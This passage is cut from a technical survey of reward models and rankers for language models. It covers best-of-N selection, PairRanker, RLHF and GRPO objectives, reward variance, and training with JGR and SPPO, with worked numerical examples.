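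To choose among several responses, PairRanker fills in a matrix of these confidences. Here is an invented example for three of the skier sentences. Each row is the response placed first in the model's input, and each column is the one placed second.

| | Skis down | Carried one ski | Ski the mountain skier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Skis down** | – | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| **Carried one ski** | 0.1 | – | 0.6 |
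| **Ski the mountain skier** | −0.8 | −0.4 | – |

The values 0.5 and 0.1 contradict each other, since both slightly favor the sentence that comes first. PairRanker deals with this by using both orders: a response's total is the sum of its row minus the sum of its column. "Skis down" gets (0.5 + 1.2) − (0.1 − 0.8) = 2.4, and the other two get 0.6 and −3.0.

The full matrix takes N(N − 1) runs, or 110 for eleven responses. The shortcut described earlier, which keeps the winner of each comparison, is a single pass of bubble sort. It takes N − 1 comparisons, each run in both orders, so eleven responses need 20 runs. In the skier example, the single pass also picks "Skis down", but it can miss the response with the highest total because pairwise judgments don't always form a consistent order. Jiang and colleagues found that the full matrix gave the best results but that the single pass was a good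 choice when computing time was limited.

The test of PairRanker used 5,000 prompts that eleven language models had answered. For each prompt, ChatGPT compared every pair of responses, and the responses were ranked by number of wins. PairRanker was trained on scores from BARTScore, an automatic measure that uses a language model to compare a response with a reference answer. The table gives the average rank of the chosen response, where 1 is best.

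| How the response was chosen | Average rank |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 6.14 |
| Always from OpenAssistant, the best single model | 3.90 |
| Highest BARTScore, using the reference | 3.69 |
| PairRanker, without the reference | 3.20 |

PairRanker chose better responses than BARTScore, the metric that supplied its training labels, even though BARTScore had access to the reference answer. This supports the idea that training averages out some of the noise in automatic labels. PairRanker also had a better average rank than rankers that scored responses one at a time.

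But PairRanker did worse than OpenAssistant alone on another measure. ChatGPT judged PairRanker's choices to be at least as good as the responses of Vicuna, the second-best model, on 54.8% of prompts, compared with 62.8% for OpenAssistant's responses. ChatGPT was the only judge because Jiang and colleagues couldn't afford a large human evaluation.

### General reward models on questions with checkable answers

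A reward model trained on human preferences can also choose among answers to mathematics or programming problems, where an answer key or tests can show how often it chose correctly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested 13 reward models this way. Four language models each wrote 32 responses per prompt, using prompts from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, difficult science questions, programming and following precise instructions. The researchers removed prompts where nearly all the responses were right or nearly all were wrong. Every remaining set of 32 had at least one correct response, so a perfect judge could score 100%.

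The best reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 65.0%, while always choosing the longest response gave 47.3%. Size predicted performance poorly, since a reward model with 340 billion parameters averaged 57.4% and one with 8 billion averaged 59.7%. In mathematics, the best reward model scored 60.7% and choosing the longest response scored 34.9%, but the gap was smaller on the difficult science questions, where they scored 49.9% and 42.0%.

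Choosing from more responses often gave worse results. All 13 reward models scored lower with all 32 responses than at their best number of responses, and this held for responses from each of the four language models. Some drop is expected, because random variation inflates any peak picked out afterward. The larger drops are harder to explain this way. For example, one 7-billion-parameter reward model fell from 56.5% to 46.2% when choosing among responses from Claude 3 Haiku.

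Newer reward models still have this problem. Yano and colleagues tested six that rank near the top of RewardBench 2, including four from Liu and colleagues and one from Malik and colleagues. They used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more, a pattern that eventually leads to bad choices. As the number of responses grew, accuracy often rose more slowly than with a perfect judge, leveled off or fell.

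Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop sampling before accuracy declines. Because the correct responses aren't known when the system is in use, their method fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the correct responses. It then estimates the crossing point from the formula given earlier and stops there, but never before 32 samples. For one reward model whose accuracy often declined with more samples, the method was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N on the affected datasets and used fewer samples. Where accuracy was still rising, it didn't help. The method also assumes that correct responses score higher on average, so it could fail with a reward model that scores incorrect ones higher.

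*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports results for scorers built for reasoning on 500 MATH problems, averaged over six language models and over selections from 8 to 128 responses. A single response was right 64.4% of the time. Selection with learned reward models raised this to between 72.1% and 74.4%.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a selector on data that contain answers but no worked reasoning. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the selector chose among 32 responses that included at least one right and one wrong. It chose a wrong response for 3.1% of these puzzles, compared with 24.7% for majority voting.

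A selector can also be a language model that reads the candidates and writes its choice. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to do this. The model consistently beat majority voting in mathematics and programming, and in several cases it did better than much larger models. The gains were larger and more reliable in mathematics than in programming.

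These figures come from different problems and different sets of responses, so they don't show whether a general reward model or a specialized scorer selects better. Someone choosing among general reward models can also look at more than the average score on Malik and colleagues' benchmark. Its mathematics section was an especially good predictor of how well a reward model selects answers to other mathematics problems and to programming tasks. The benchmark was a weaker predictor of selection on tasks with precise formatting instructions.

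### What selection costs to run

Generating the responses usually takes most of the computation in best-of-N selection. With N = 17, the language model generates 17 responses for each prompt, and the user sees only one. The computation added by the scorer depends on its size. Cappy adds little because it has about 3% as many parameters as FLAN-T5-XXL. A reward model as large as the language model roughly doubles the arithmetic, but scoring takes less time than generation because the reward model can process all the words of a response at once.

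Removing the reward model therefore saves less than half of the total computation, as Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Reusing Embeddings*. They argue that the greater benefit is not having to keep a second large model in memory. Language Ranker adds 300,000 parameters, while the Llama reward model adds about 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a response's hidden state takes up only 8 kilobytes, so a company could run the language model on its servers while each user's device trains and runs a personal ranker.

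However, these rankers need access to the language model's internals. Many commercial models don't offer it, and Zhang and colleagues note that some widely used software for running open models doesn't fully support it yet. A ranker trained on one model's hidden states also can't be expected to work on another's. Cappy and ordinary reward models read text, so they can score responses from any source. SWIFT, the scorer Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, partly avoids the access problem because it can also work from a model's raw word scores, which some closed models provide. It consists only of linear layers and has less than 0.005% of the parameters of the reward models it outperformed.

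Small scorers also reduce the computing time needed for research. Testing a reward model on 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, for three language models and two datasets, means scoring six million responses. Sun and colleagues estimate that this takes more than 100 GPU hours with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They instead store a hidden state for each response once and reuse it for every new scorer, after which a test usually takes less than a minute. A small network also trains in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 79 minutes on a GPU for a 2-billion-parameter reward model.

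The small scorers gave up some accuracy in exchange. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds on preferences simulated by an existing reward model. On harmlessness, the small scorers consistently matched the 2-billion-parameter reward model, and they did at least as well when labels were scarce or very noisy. On helpfulness they fell behind, because the larger model improved more with additional and more accurate labels.

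## What must a score supply for training that selection does not need?

Best-of-N selection uses the scores only to find the best response. Training also uses the gaps between scores, which determine how likely the policy becomes to write each response again. Two reward models that rank every response in the same order can therefore train different policies.

### The RLHF objective

RLHF looks for a policy π with a high expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref. For a prompt *x*, the quantity to maximize is

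$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

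*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best possible policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The solution multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), then divides by *Z*(*x*) so the probabilities add to one. Suppose a model can write only three responses, all equally likely at the start, and β = 1. The table shows the solution for two sets of scores.

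| | Best response | Middle response | Worst response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Solution for scores 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Solution for scores 2, 0.1, 0 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Selection would choose the same response with either set of scores. But the policy trained on the second set produces the middle response only half as often as the policy trained on the first, because the second set scores that response so close to the worst one.

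The first policy still writes the worst response 9% of the time because always writing the best one would add more penalty than reward. Its average reward is 1.58 and its penalty is 0.27, which leaves 1.31. Always writing the best response would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 3, about 1.10, which leaves 0.90. The untrained model has an average reward of 1 and no penalty.

With a smaller β, the size of the gaps between scores matters less. At β = 0.1, both sets of scores give the best response a probability above 99.99%, so the policy almost always produces the response that selection would pick.

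### Adding a constant to the scores

Adding a constant *c* to all the scores for one prompt multiplies every exp(*r*/β) by the same factor, exp(*c*/β). *Z*(*x*) grows by that factor too, so the solution doesn't change. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. So it does no harm that Bradley-Terry training leaves this constant undetermined for every prompt.

DPO relies on the same fact. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

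$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. The remaining terms contain only the policy and the starting model, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

In practice, the constant can still disturb reinforcement learning. A real model has too many possible responses to compute the solution, so training samples some of them and adjusts the policy a little at a time. The simplest method changes a sampled response's probability in proportion to its reward. The next table, which ignores the KL penalty and the learning rate, shows how one sample changes the best response's logit, the number from which the model computes that response's probability.

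| Sampled response | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 102, 101, 100 | Scores 1, 0, −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | +1.33 | +68.00 | +0.67 |
| Middle | −0.33 | −33.67 | 0 |
| Worst | 0 | −33.33 | +0.33 |
| Average | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The averages are equal because subtracting a constant from the rewards doesn't change the expected gradient, a general result that *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) uses. But with scores around 100, individual updates are so large that a few samples give almost no information about the average.

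Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each reward. The baseline is an estimate of the policy's expected reward on that prompt, and PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to produce it. If the reward model adds a different constant to its scores on each prompt, the critic has to learn those differences, and its errors add noise to the updates.

Comparing scores across prompts also causes problems. If a developer caps all rewards at 10 to limit outliers, responses that score 12, 11 and 10 on one prompt all get the same reward, so training can't distinguish them, while responses that score 2, 1 and 0 on another prompt are unaffected. The same problem arises if the developer keeps every response above a fixed score for further training.

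### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm standardizes their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full objective in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio to remove any gain from moving the policy too far on a single group of samples, and includes a KL penalty.

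For the two sets of scores above, the advantages are:

| Scores | Best response | Middle response | Worst response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 2, 0.1, 0 | 1.41 | −0.65 | −0.76 |

With the first set of scores, the middle response is exactly average, so GRPO pushes it neither up nor down. With the second set, GRPO pushes it down almost as hard as the worst response, even though the ranking is the same.

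Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the rewards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also show in *RRC* that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. This makes GRPO convenient for reward models that score on different scales. But scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 produce the same advantages as 2, 1 and 0, so GRPO can turn tiny, meaningless differences into full-sized updates.

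Standardizing can't help when all the rewards in a group are equal. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. This is common with right-or-wrong rewards. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight independent attempts right in 43% of groups. A reward model with decimal scores would still score those eight correct responses differently, which could help or harm training.

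*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, for rewards of +1 and −1, the largest possible gradient from a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, so it is greatest when half the responses are right. In a group of eight, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 8 when four responses are right and about 5.3 when one is.

*MMR1* (2025) argues more generally that prompts with higher reward variance guarantee larger expected improvements under GRPO. This can't apply to variance that comes only from the scale of the scores, because doubling every score quadruples the variance but leaves the advantages unchanged. With right-or-wrong rewards, the variance depends on how evenly the group splits between right and wrong answers, which does affect the advantages.

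### Order preservation and margin awareness

Wang and colleagues name two requirements for a reward. Order preservation means that the better of two responses to a prompt gets the higher reward. Margin awareness means that the difference between their rewards is proportional to the difference in their quality. Writing *q* for true quality, the second requirement is

$$r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j) \propto q(x,y_i) - q(x,y_j)$$

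A reward that meets both requirements equals the true quality multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. GRPO removes the multiplier and the constant, so the advantages are the same as those computed from the true quality. If the true qualities in the example are 2, 1 and 0, scores of 2, 0.1 and 0 preserve the order but get the margins wrong. Selection only needs the best response to come first, so the order of the others doesn't matter.

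Wang and colleagues found that a reward model can rank responses much better without being much better for training. They trained a discriminative and a generative reward model on the same preferences, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama. The generative model did much better on two ranking benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, its reward for a response was the probability it assigned to that response being preferred over a reference response from the current policy. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, the resulting policy won 31.4% of comparisons, against 30.5% for the policy trained with the discriminative model.

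Wang and colleagues explain that these probabilities often collapse when the generative model writes out its reasoning before choosing. Suppose three responses get probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.01. Their advantages are 0.72, 0.70 and −1.41, so the policy learns to avoid the third response but learns almost nothing about which of the other two is better. They get better results by building the reward from rankings instead.

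Margin awareness is hard to check because nobody can observe true quality. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gap between two scores reflects how strongly the training labels favor one response, which isn't the same as how much better that response is. A gap of 0.1, for instance, means that about 52% of people should prefer the higher-scoring response. Nearly everyone might prefer an essay with one typo removed, even though the improvement is small, while opinions might divide evenly on two essays that differ in substance.

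When automatic labels come from an answer key, a right answer always beats a wrong one, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens. The size of the gap depends partly on when training stops. Cappy's regression training avoids this because each response has a target score, but the gaps it learns are differences in Rouge-L.

Some questions in Malik and colleagues' benchmark have several correct answers, and these test the margins between scores. A reward model gets credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it scored "red" far above "green" when the question asked for a color of the rainbow, selection would still return a correct answer, but training on those scores would make the policy answer "red" nearly every time.

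### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of response pairs it puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that training also depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's likely responses are. If *y* and *y′* are two independent responses from the policy, the reward variance for a prompt is

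$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

If three equally likely responses score 2, 1 and 0, the variance of their scores is 0.67. If they score 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the order is the same but the variance is 10,000 times smaller.

A developer could fix that example by multiplying the scores by 100, and Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. But most of a reward model's range can come from responses that the policy hardly ever writes. Suppose it gives gibberish −1 and the policy's three usual responses 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. Its scores are well spread out overall, but the differences that matter to training this policy are tiny.

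Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The argument has two steps:

1. A language model turns logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. For such a model, a low reward variance means a small gradient, so the policy changes slowly at first.
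2. The higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly as training proceeds.

The limit applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's score, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve much on any measure.

They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong can be fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than any other, and the policy quickly learns to produce it. These are extreme cases, so they don't show how often accuracy is a poor guide to training speed in practice. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate logit for every possible response.

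The best reward model for training depends on the policy. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that almost never writes the first response will learn very slowly from the first model, but it may learn quickly from the second.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences between pairs of responses. For some prompts both responses came from the policy, and for the rest they came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The share of each varied across the five models. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models,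 the sixth model and ArmoRM.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

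They then used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The algorithm, RLOO, compares each reward with the average of the others for the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The compressed version of ArmoRM raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. As training continued, the true reward leveled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could start to fall.

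After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy may not generalize, because the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including one that the researchers built to be accurate but slow. The correlations also measure early progress, when variance should matter most.

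A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. No reward model was best for every policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, produced the highest reward variance for every policy, and its own reward rose the most. But it was too inaccurate for that increase to bring a higher true reward.

GRPO should reduce the problem when a reward model only compresses its scores, because dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again. But this also magnifies errors by the same factor, so the real differences between scores must still be larger than the noise.

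### Does benchmark accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) called the underlying problem "objective mismatch". Developers train a reward model to agree with recorded preferences, train a policy to raise that model's score, and then judge the policy by other tests. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

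On one benchmark, the reward model RRM-32B wrote an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy can easily add lists without becoming more sympathetic.

Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, benchmark accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a choice counted as correct only if the reason was also sound. The gap may be smaller with other reward models. Lai and colleagues tested only a few, and most scored between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, a narrow range for measuring a correlation. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons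 and checked the answers against them.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. The largest reward model it tested, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best style-corrected results on a chat benchmark. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* provides the main evidence in favor of accuracy. The researchers used nine reward models to train nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, then collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users who didn't know which model had written which response. Accuracy on earlier human votes was the best predictor of the results, with a correlation of about 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did.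 The paper suggests that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category.

This result is compatible with the argument about margins because the training method was DPO. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses. The highest-scoring one became the preferred response, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked one became the rejected response. The training data therefore depended only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them. The researchers caution that other algorithms, such as PPO, may require different properties in a reward model.

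Malik and colleagues did use PPO, with 17 reward models. Benchmark scores made little difference as long as the reward model suited the policy. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and most reasonably accurate reward models raised that to about 60.3, the average DPO reached on the same kind of preference data. Results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy, or when a different collection of training prompts was used.

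*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how well reward models judge responses for individual users. The rank correlation between its scores and later results was 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for PPO. These results complicate the idea that benchmarks predict selection well and training badly. Both correlations are weak, and the values suggest that the comparison included only six reward models.

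Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own setup instead of downloading the finished model. This is sensible when a developer has the resources, but a downloaded reward model can still work, as it did for Rufus-Air on chat prompts. A short training run with the actual policy tests a reward model more directly than any benchmark.

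## What happens when a ranker supplies the reward?

Tan and colleagues tested Cappy only as a selector and never trained a language model on its scores, so evidence about using rankers to supply rewards has to come from other systems, such as JGR and SPPO. JGR's ranker learned from automatic labels, while SPPO uses one that learned mostly from human judgments.

### Training a generator and a ranker together

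*Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2022) is probably the closest thing to a test of Cappy as a reward model. Its method, JGR, trains two small networks together. The generator, BART, is the policy. Like Cappy, the ranker starts from RoBERTa and scores one response at a time, but each JGR ranker serves only one task.

BART first learns to imitate the reference answers. Training then alternates between two phases:

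1. **Update the ranker.** The generator writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a program gives each one a matching score, which measures its overlap with the reference answer. The response with the highest matching score becomes the positive example, and the two with the lowest become the negatives.
2. **Update the generator.** The generator writes eight new responses to each prompt, and each response gets a reward. Training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

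For news summaries, each phase lasts 500 training steps before the other takes over. The ranker's loss treats its scores *s* as a choice among the positive example *y⁺* and the negatives *y⁻*:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s(y^+)}}{e^{s(y^+)} + \sum_{y^-} e^{s(y^-)}}$$

With a single negative, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The generator's reward for a response *y* is the sum of its matching score Δ and its ranker score:

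$$R(y) = \Delta(y, y_{\text{ref}}) + s(y)$$

The table applies this to the four skier sentences, with Rouge-L as the matching score and the invented scores from earlier as the ranker's.

| Response | Matching score | Ranker score | Reward | Reward minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A skier skis down the mountain. | 0.91 | 2 | 2.91 | +2.46 |
| The skier carried one ski up the mountain. | 0.46 | 1 | 1.46 | +1.01 |
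| Ski the mountain skier. | 0.44 | −1 | −0.56 | −1.01 |
| There was fresh snow this morning. | 0.00 | −2 | −2.00 | −2.45 |

If these were the samples for a ranker update, the top sentence would be the positive example and the bottom two the negatives. The ranker gives the top sentence a 93.6% chance of being the best of those three, so the loss is only 0.066. The sentence about carrying one ski affects only the generator's update.

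The generator's training also includes the ordinary loss for imitating reference answers, which should keep it from drifting too far as it optimizes the reward.

### What JGR achieved

Shen and colleagues tested JGR on four tasks. The last column of the table shows the results when the trained generator writes 16 responses and the ranker picks one.

| Task | Measure | BART | After JGR training | With reranking |
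| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | Average Rouge | 35.45 | 37.93 | 38.57 |
| Summaries of chats | Average Rouge | 43.22 | 44.33 | 44.76 |
| Writing questions about a passage | Rouge-L | 51.46 | 52.79 | 53.57 |
| Dialogue | BLEU-2 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

The generator improved on all four tasks, and most of the improvement remained without the ranker. A few other measures got worse. In dialogue, for example, the share of distinct two-word sequences (a rough measure of variety) fell from 8.0% to 6.2%, although reranking restored it to 8.0%.

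The training also rewarded these measures, so they can't show whether the text is better in other ways. Three annotators compared summaries of 100 news articles by the JGR-trained generator and by BART. They preferred the JGR summary for factual consistency on 61 articles and the BART summary on 32. For informativeness they preferred JGR by 58 to 39, a less certain lead with so few articles, and the two were about even on readability. Automatic measures of factual consistency also rose. The reward was built entirely from word overlap, yet people judged the resulting summaries more accurate, at least at this scale and for a task with reference answers.

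### Why train on the ranker instead of the metric?

A program can compute the matching score for every training response, so JGR might not need a ranker. Shen and colleagues tested this on the news summaries by changing the reward.

| Reward | Average Rouge |
| --- | --- |
| None (BART) | 35.45 |
| Matching score only | 35.54 |
| Score from a model trained to predict the matching score | 36.25 |
| Ranker score only | 37.85 |
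| Matching score plus ranker score | 37.93 |

Training with Rouge as the reward hardly improved Rouge scores, while training with a ranker that had learned from Rouge raised them by 2.4 points. Shen and colleagues argue that the ranker captures more of a text's meaning than a metric that only compares surface wording. This fits PairRanker's results, which also beat those of the metric used to produce its labels.

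The third row is the most relevant to Cappy because its reward model, like Cappy, learned to predict an overlap score by regression. That reward beat the raw metric but achieved only about a third of the ranker's gain. The choice of reward may not explain the whole gap, because this baseline also used a different reinforcement learning method, which doesn't compare several responses to the same prompt.

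The scale of the rewards could also explain part of the difference. JGR subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a reward that varies little between responses produces small updates. If the matching scores varied less than the ranker scores, they would have trained the generator more slowly, even if equally informative. Shen and colleagues don't report a test with the two rewards on the same scale.

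Adding the matching score to the ranker score raised the final result by a negligible 0.08 points. The stronger reason to combine them is that, over three runs with different random seeds, training with the combined reward gave steadier improvement, with relatively little variation between runs.

### The ranker has to keep up with the generator

JGR performed much worse when Shen and colleagues trained the ranker fully at the start and then left it unchanged. The generator scored 36.42 on news summaries, compared with 37.93 under joint training, and reranking added 0.04 points. The fixed ranker's rewards increasingly diverged from the matching scores. After about 1,000 steps, the generator's samples became much more alike, so it had less to learn from comparing them.

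Automatic labels make it easy to avoid this problem. JGR can label the generator's later samples using the same reference answers it used for the early ones, so it can update the ranker every few hundred steps without new human judgments. To update a reward model trained on human comparisons, a developer has to collect more comparisons from annotators.

The choice of training examples mattered as much as keeping them current. When the reference was the positive example, the generator's score fell to 36.82, and reranking lowered it further, to 35.63. The ranker had learned to tell references from generated text, which doesn't help when all the candidates are generated. ToolRM's training pairs carry a similar risk.

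The best negatives were the samples with the lowest matching scores. Random negatives gave 35.92, and the samples that scored just below the positive example gave 35.49, about the same as no reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the Cappy ablation, where the scorer needed responses more challenging than mismatched answers, because even JGR's worst samples were generated from the right article. The small differences in Rouge among its best samples are probably mostly noise, which a ranker would learn if trained on them.

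### Letting a ranker choose the training pairs

A ranker can also guide training by choosing pairs for DPO, which needs only a better and a worse response to each prompt. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 translations of each sentence, used an automatic metric to score them against a reference translation, and trained on the best and worst. Adding pairs with nearly equal scores made the results worse under ordinary DPO, much as close negatives did in JGR.

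A ranker that needs no reference can choose the pairs for open-ended requests, which have no reference to score against. Because the policy changes during training, developers often repeat the process in rounds, each with new responses from the latest policy. Snorkel, a model that started from Mistral 7B, went through three such rounds of DPO. Its ranker was PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter successor to PairRanker.

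SPPO, or self-play preference optimization, uses PairRM too, but it also trains on how strongly PairRM favors a response. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, ran three rounds on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, using a third of the prompts in each round. They ignored the responses that came with the prompts. One round works like this:

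1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. PairRM compares the responses with one another and estimates the probability that each would beat each other one. A response's estimated win rate is its average probability over all five, counting a comparison with itself as 50%.
3. The responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores go into the training set with their win rates.
4. The policy trains on these responses and becomes the starting point for the next round.

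Writing π_t for the policy at the start of the round and *P* for the win rate, the loss for each response is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \eta\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

where η sets the strength of the update. A response with a win rate of 70% has a target of +0.2η, so training makes it more likely. One with a win rate of 30% has a target of −0.2η, and one at 50% should stay as likely as before.

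SPPO's target policy has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, π_ref exp(*r*/β)/*Z*. SPPO uses PairRM's win rate as the reward *r*, the policy from the start of the round as the reference model, and η in place of 1/β. Wu and colleagues approximate log *Z* by the constant η/2. SPPO therefore maximizes PairRM's win rate as its reward, even though it has no separate reinforcement learning stage like PPO.

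SPPO also gives the winner and the loser separate targets. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser, so it can fall while the winner's probability stays the same or drops, as long as the loser's drops more.

Wu and colleagues take the term "self-play" from game theory and treat training as a game between two policies, each trying to write responses that PairRM prefers to the other's. They prove that the average of the policies from many rounds approaches an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact solution, and its error bound shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so it offers little assurance about three rounds.

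### SPPO's results

Wu and colleagues tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges their responses to 805 prompts against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

| Starting model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% |
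| Llama 3 8B | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% |

These were strong results for small models in 2024. The final Llama policy beat Llama 3 70B (34.4%), which is almost nine times its size, and did nearly as well as Claude 3 Opus (40.5%). With Mistral, SPPO also beat Snorkel (26.39%) and the best round of Wu and colleagues' own iterative DPO (24.23%), which used the same ranker. The result therefore depends on both the ranker and how training uses its output, which made a difference of several points. However, no people judged the responses.

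JGR and SPPO both allow a comparison between training and selecting from 16 responses. The SPPO figures are for Mistral.

| Use of the ranker | JGR, average Rouge on news summaries | SPPO, win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.45 | 17.11% |
| Selection only | 36.69 | 22.45% |
| Training only | 37.93 | 28.53% |
| Both | 38.57 | 32.13% |

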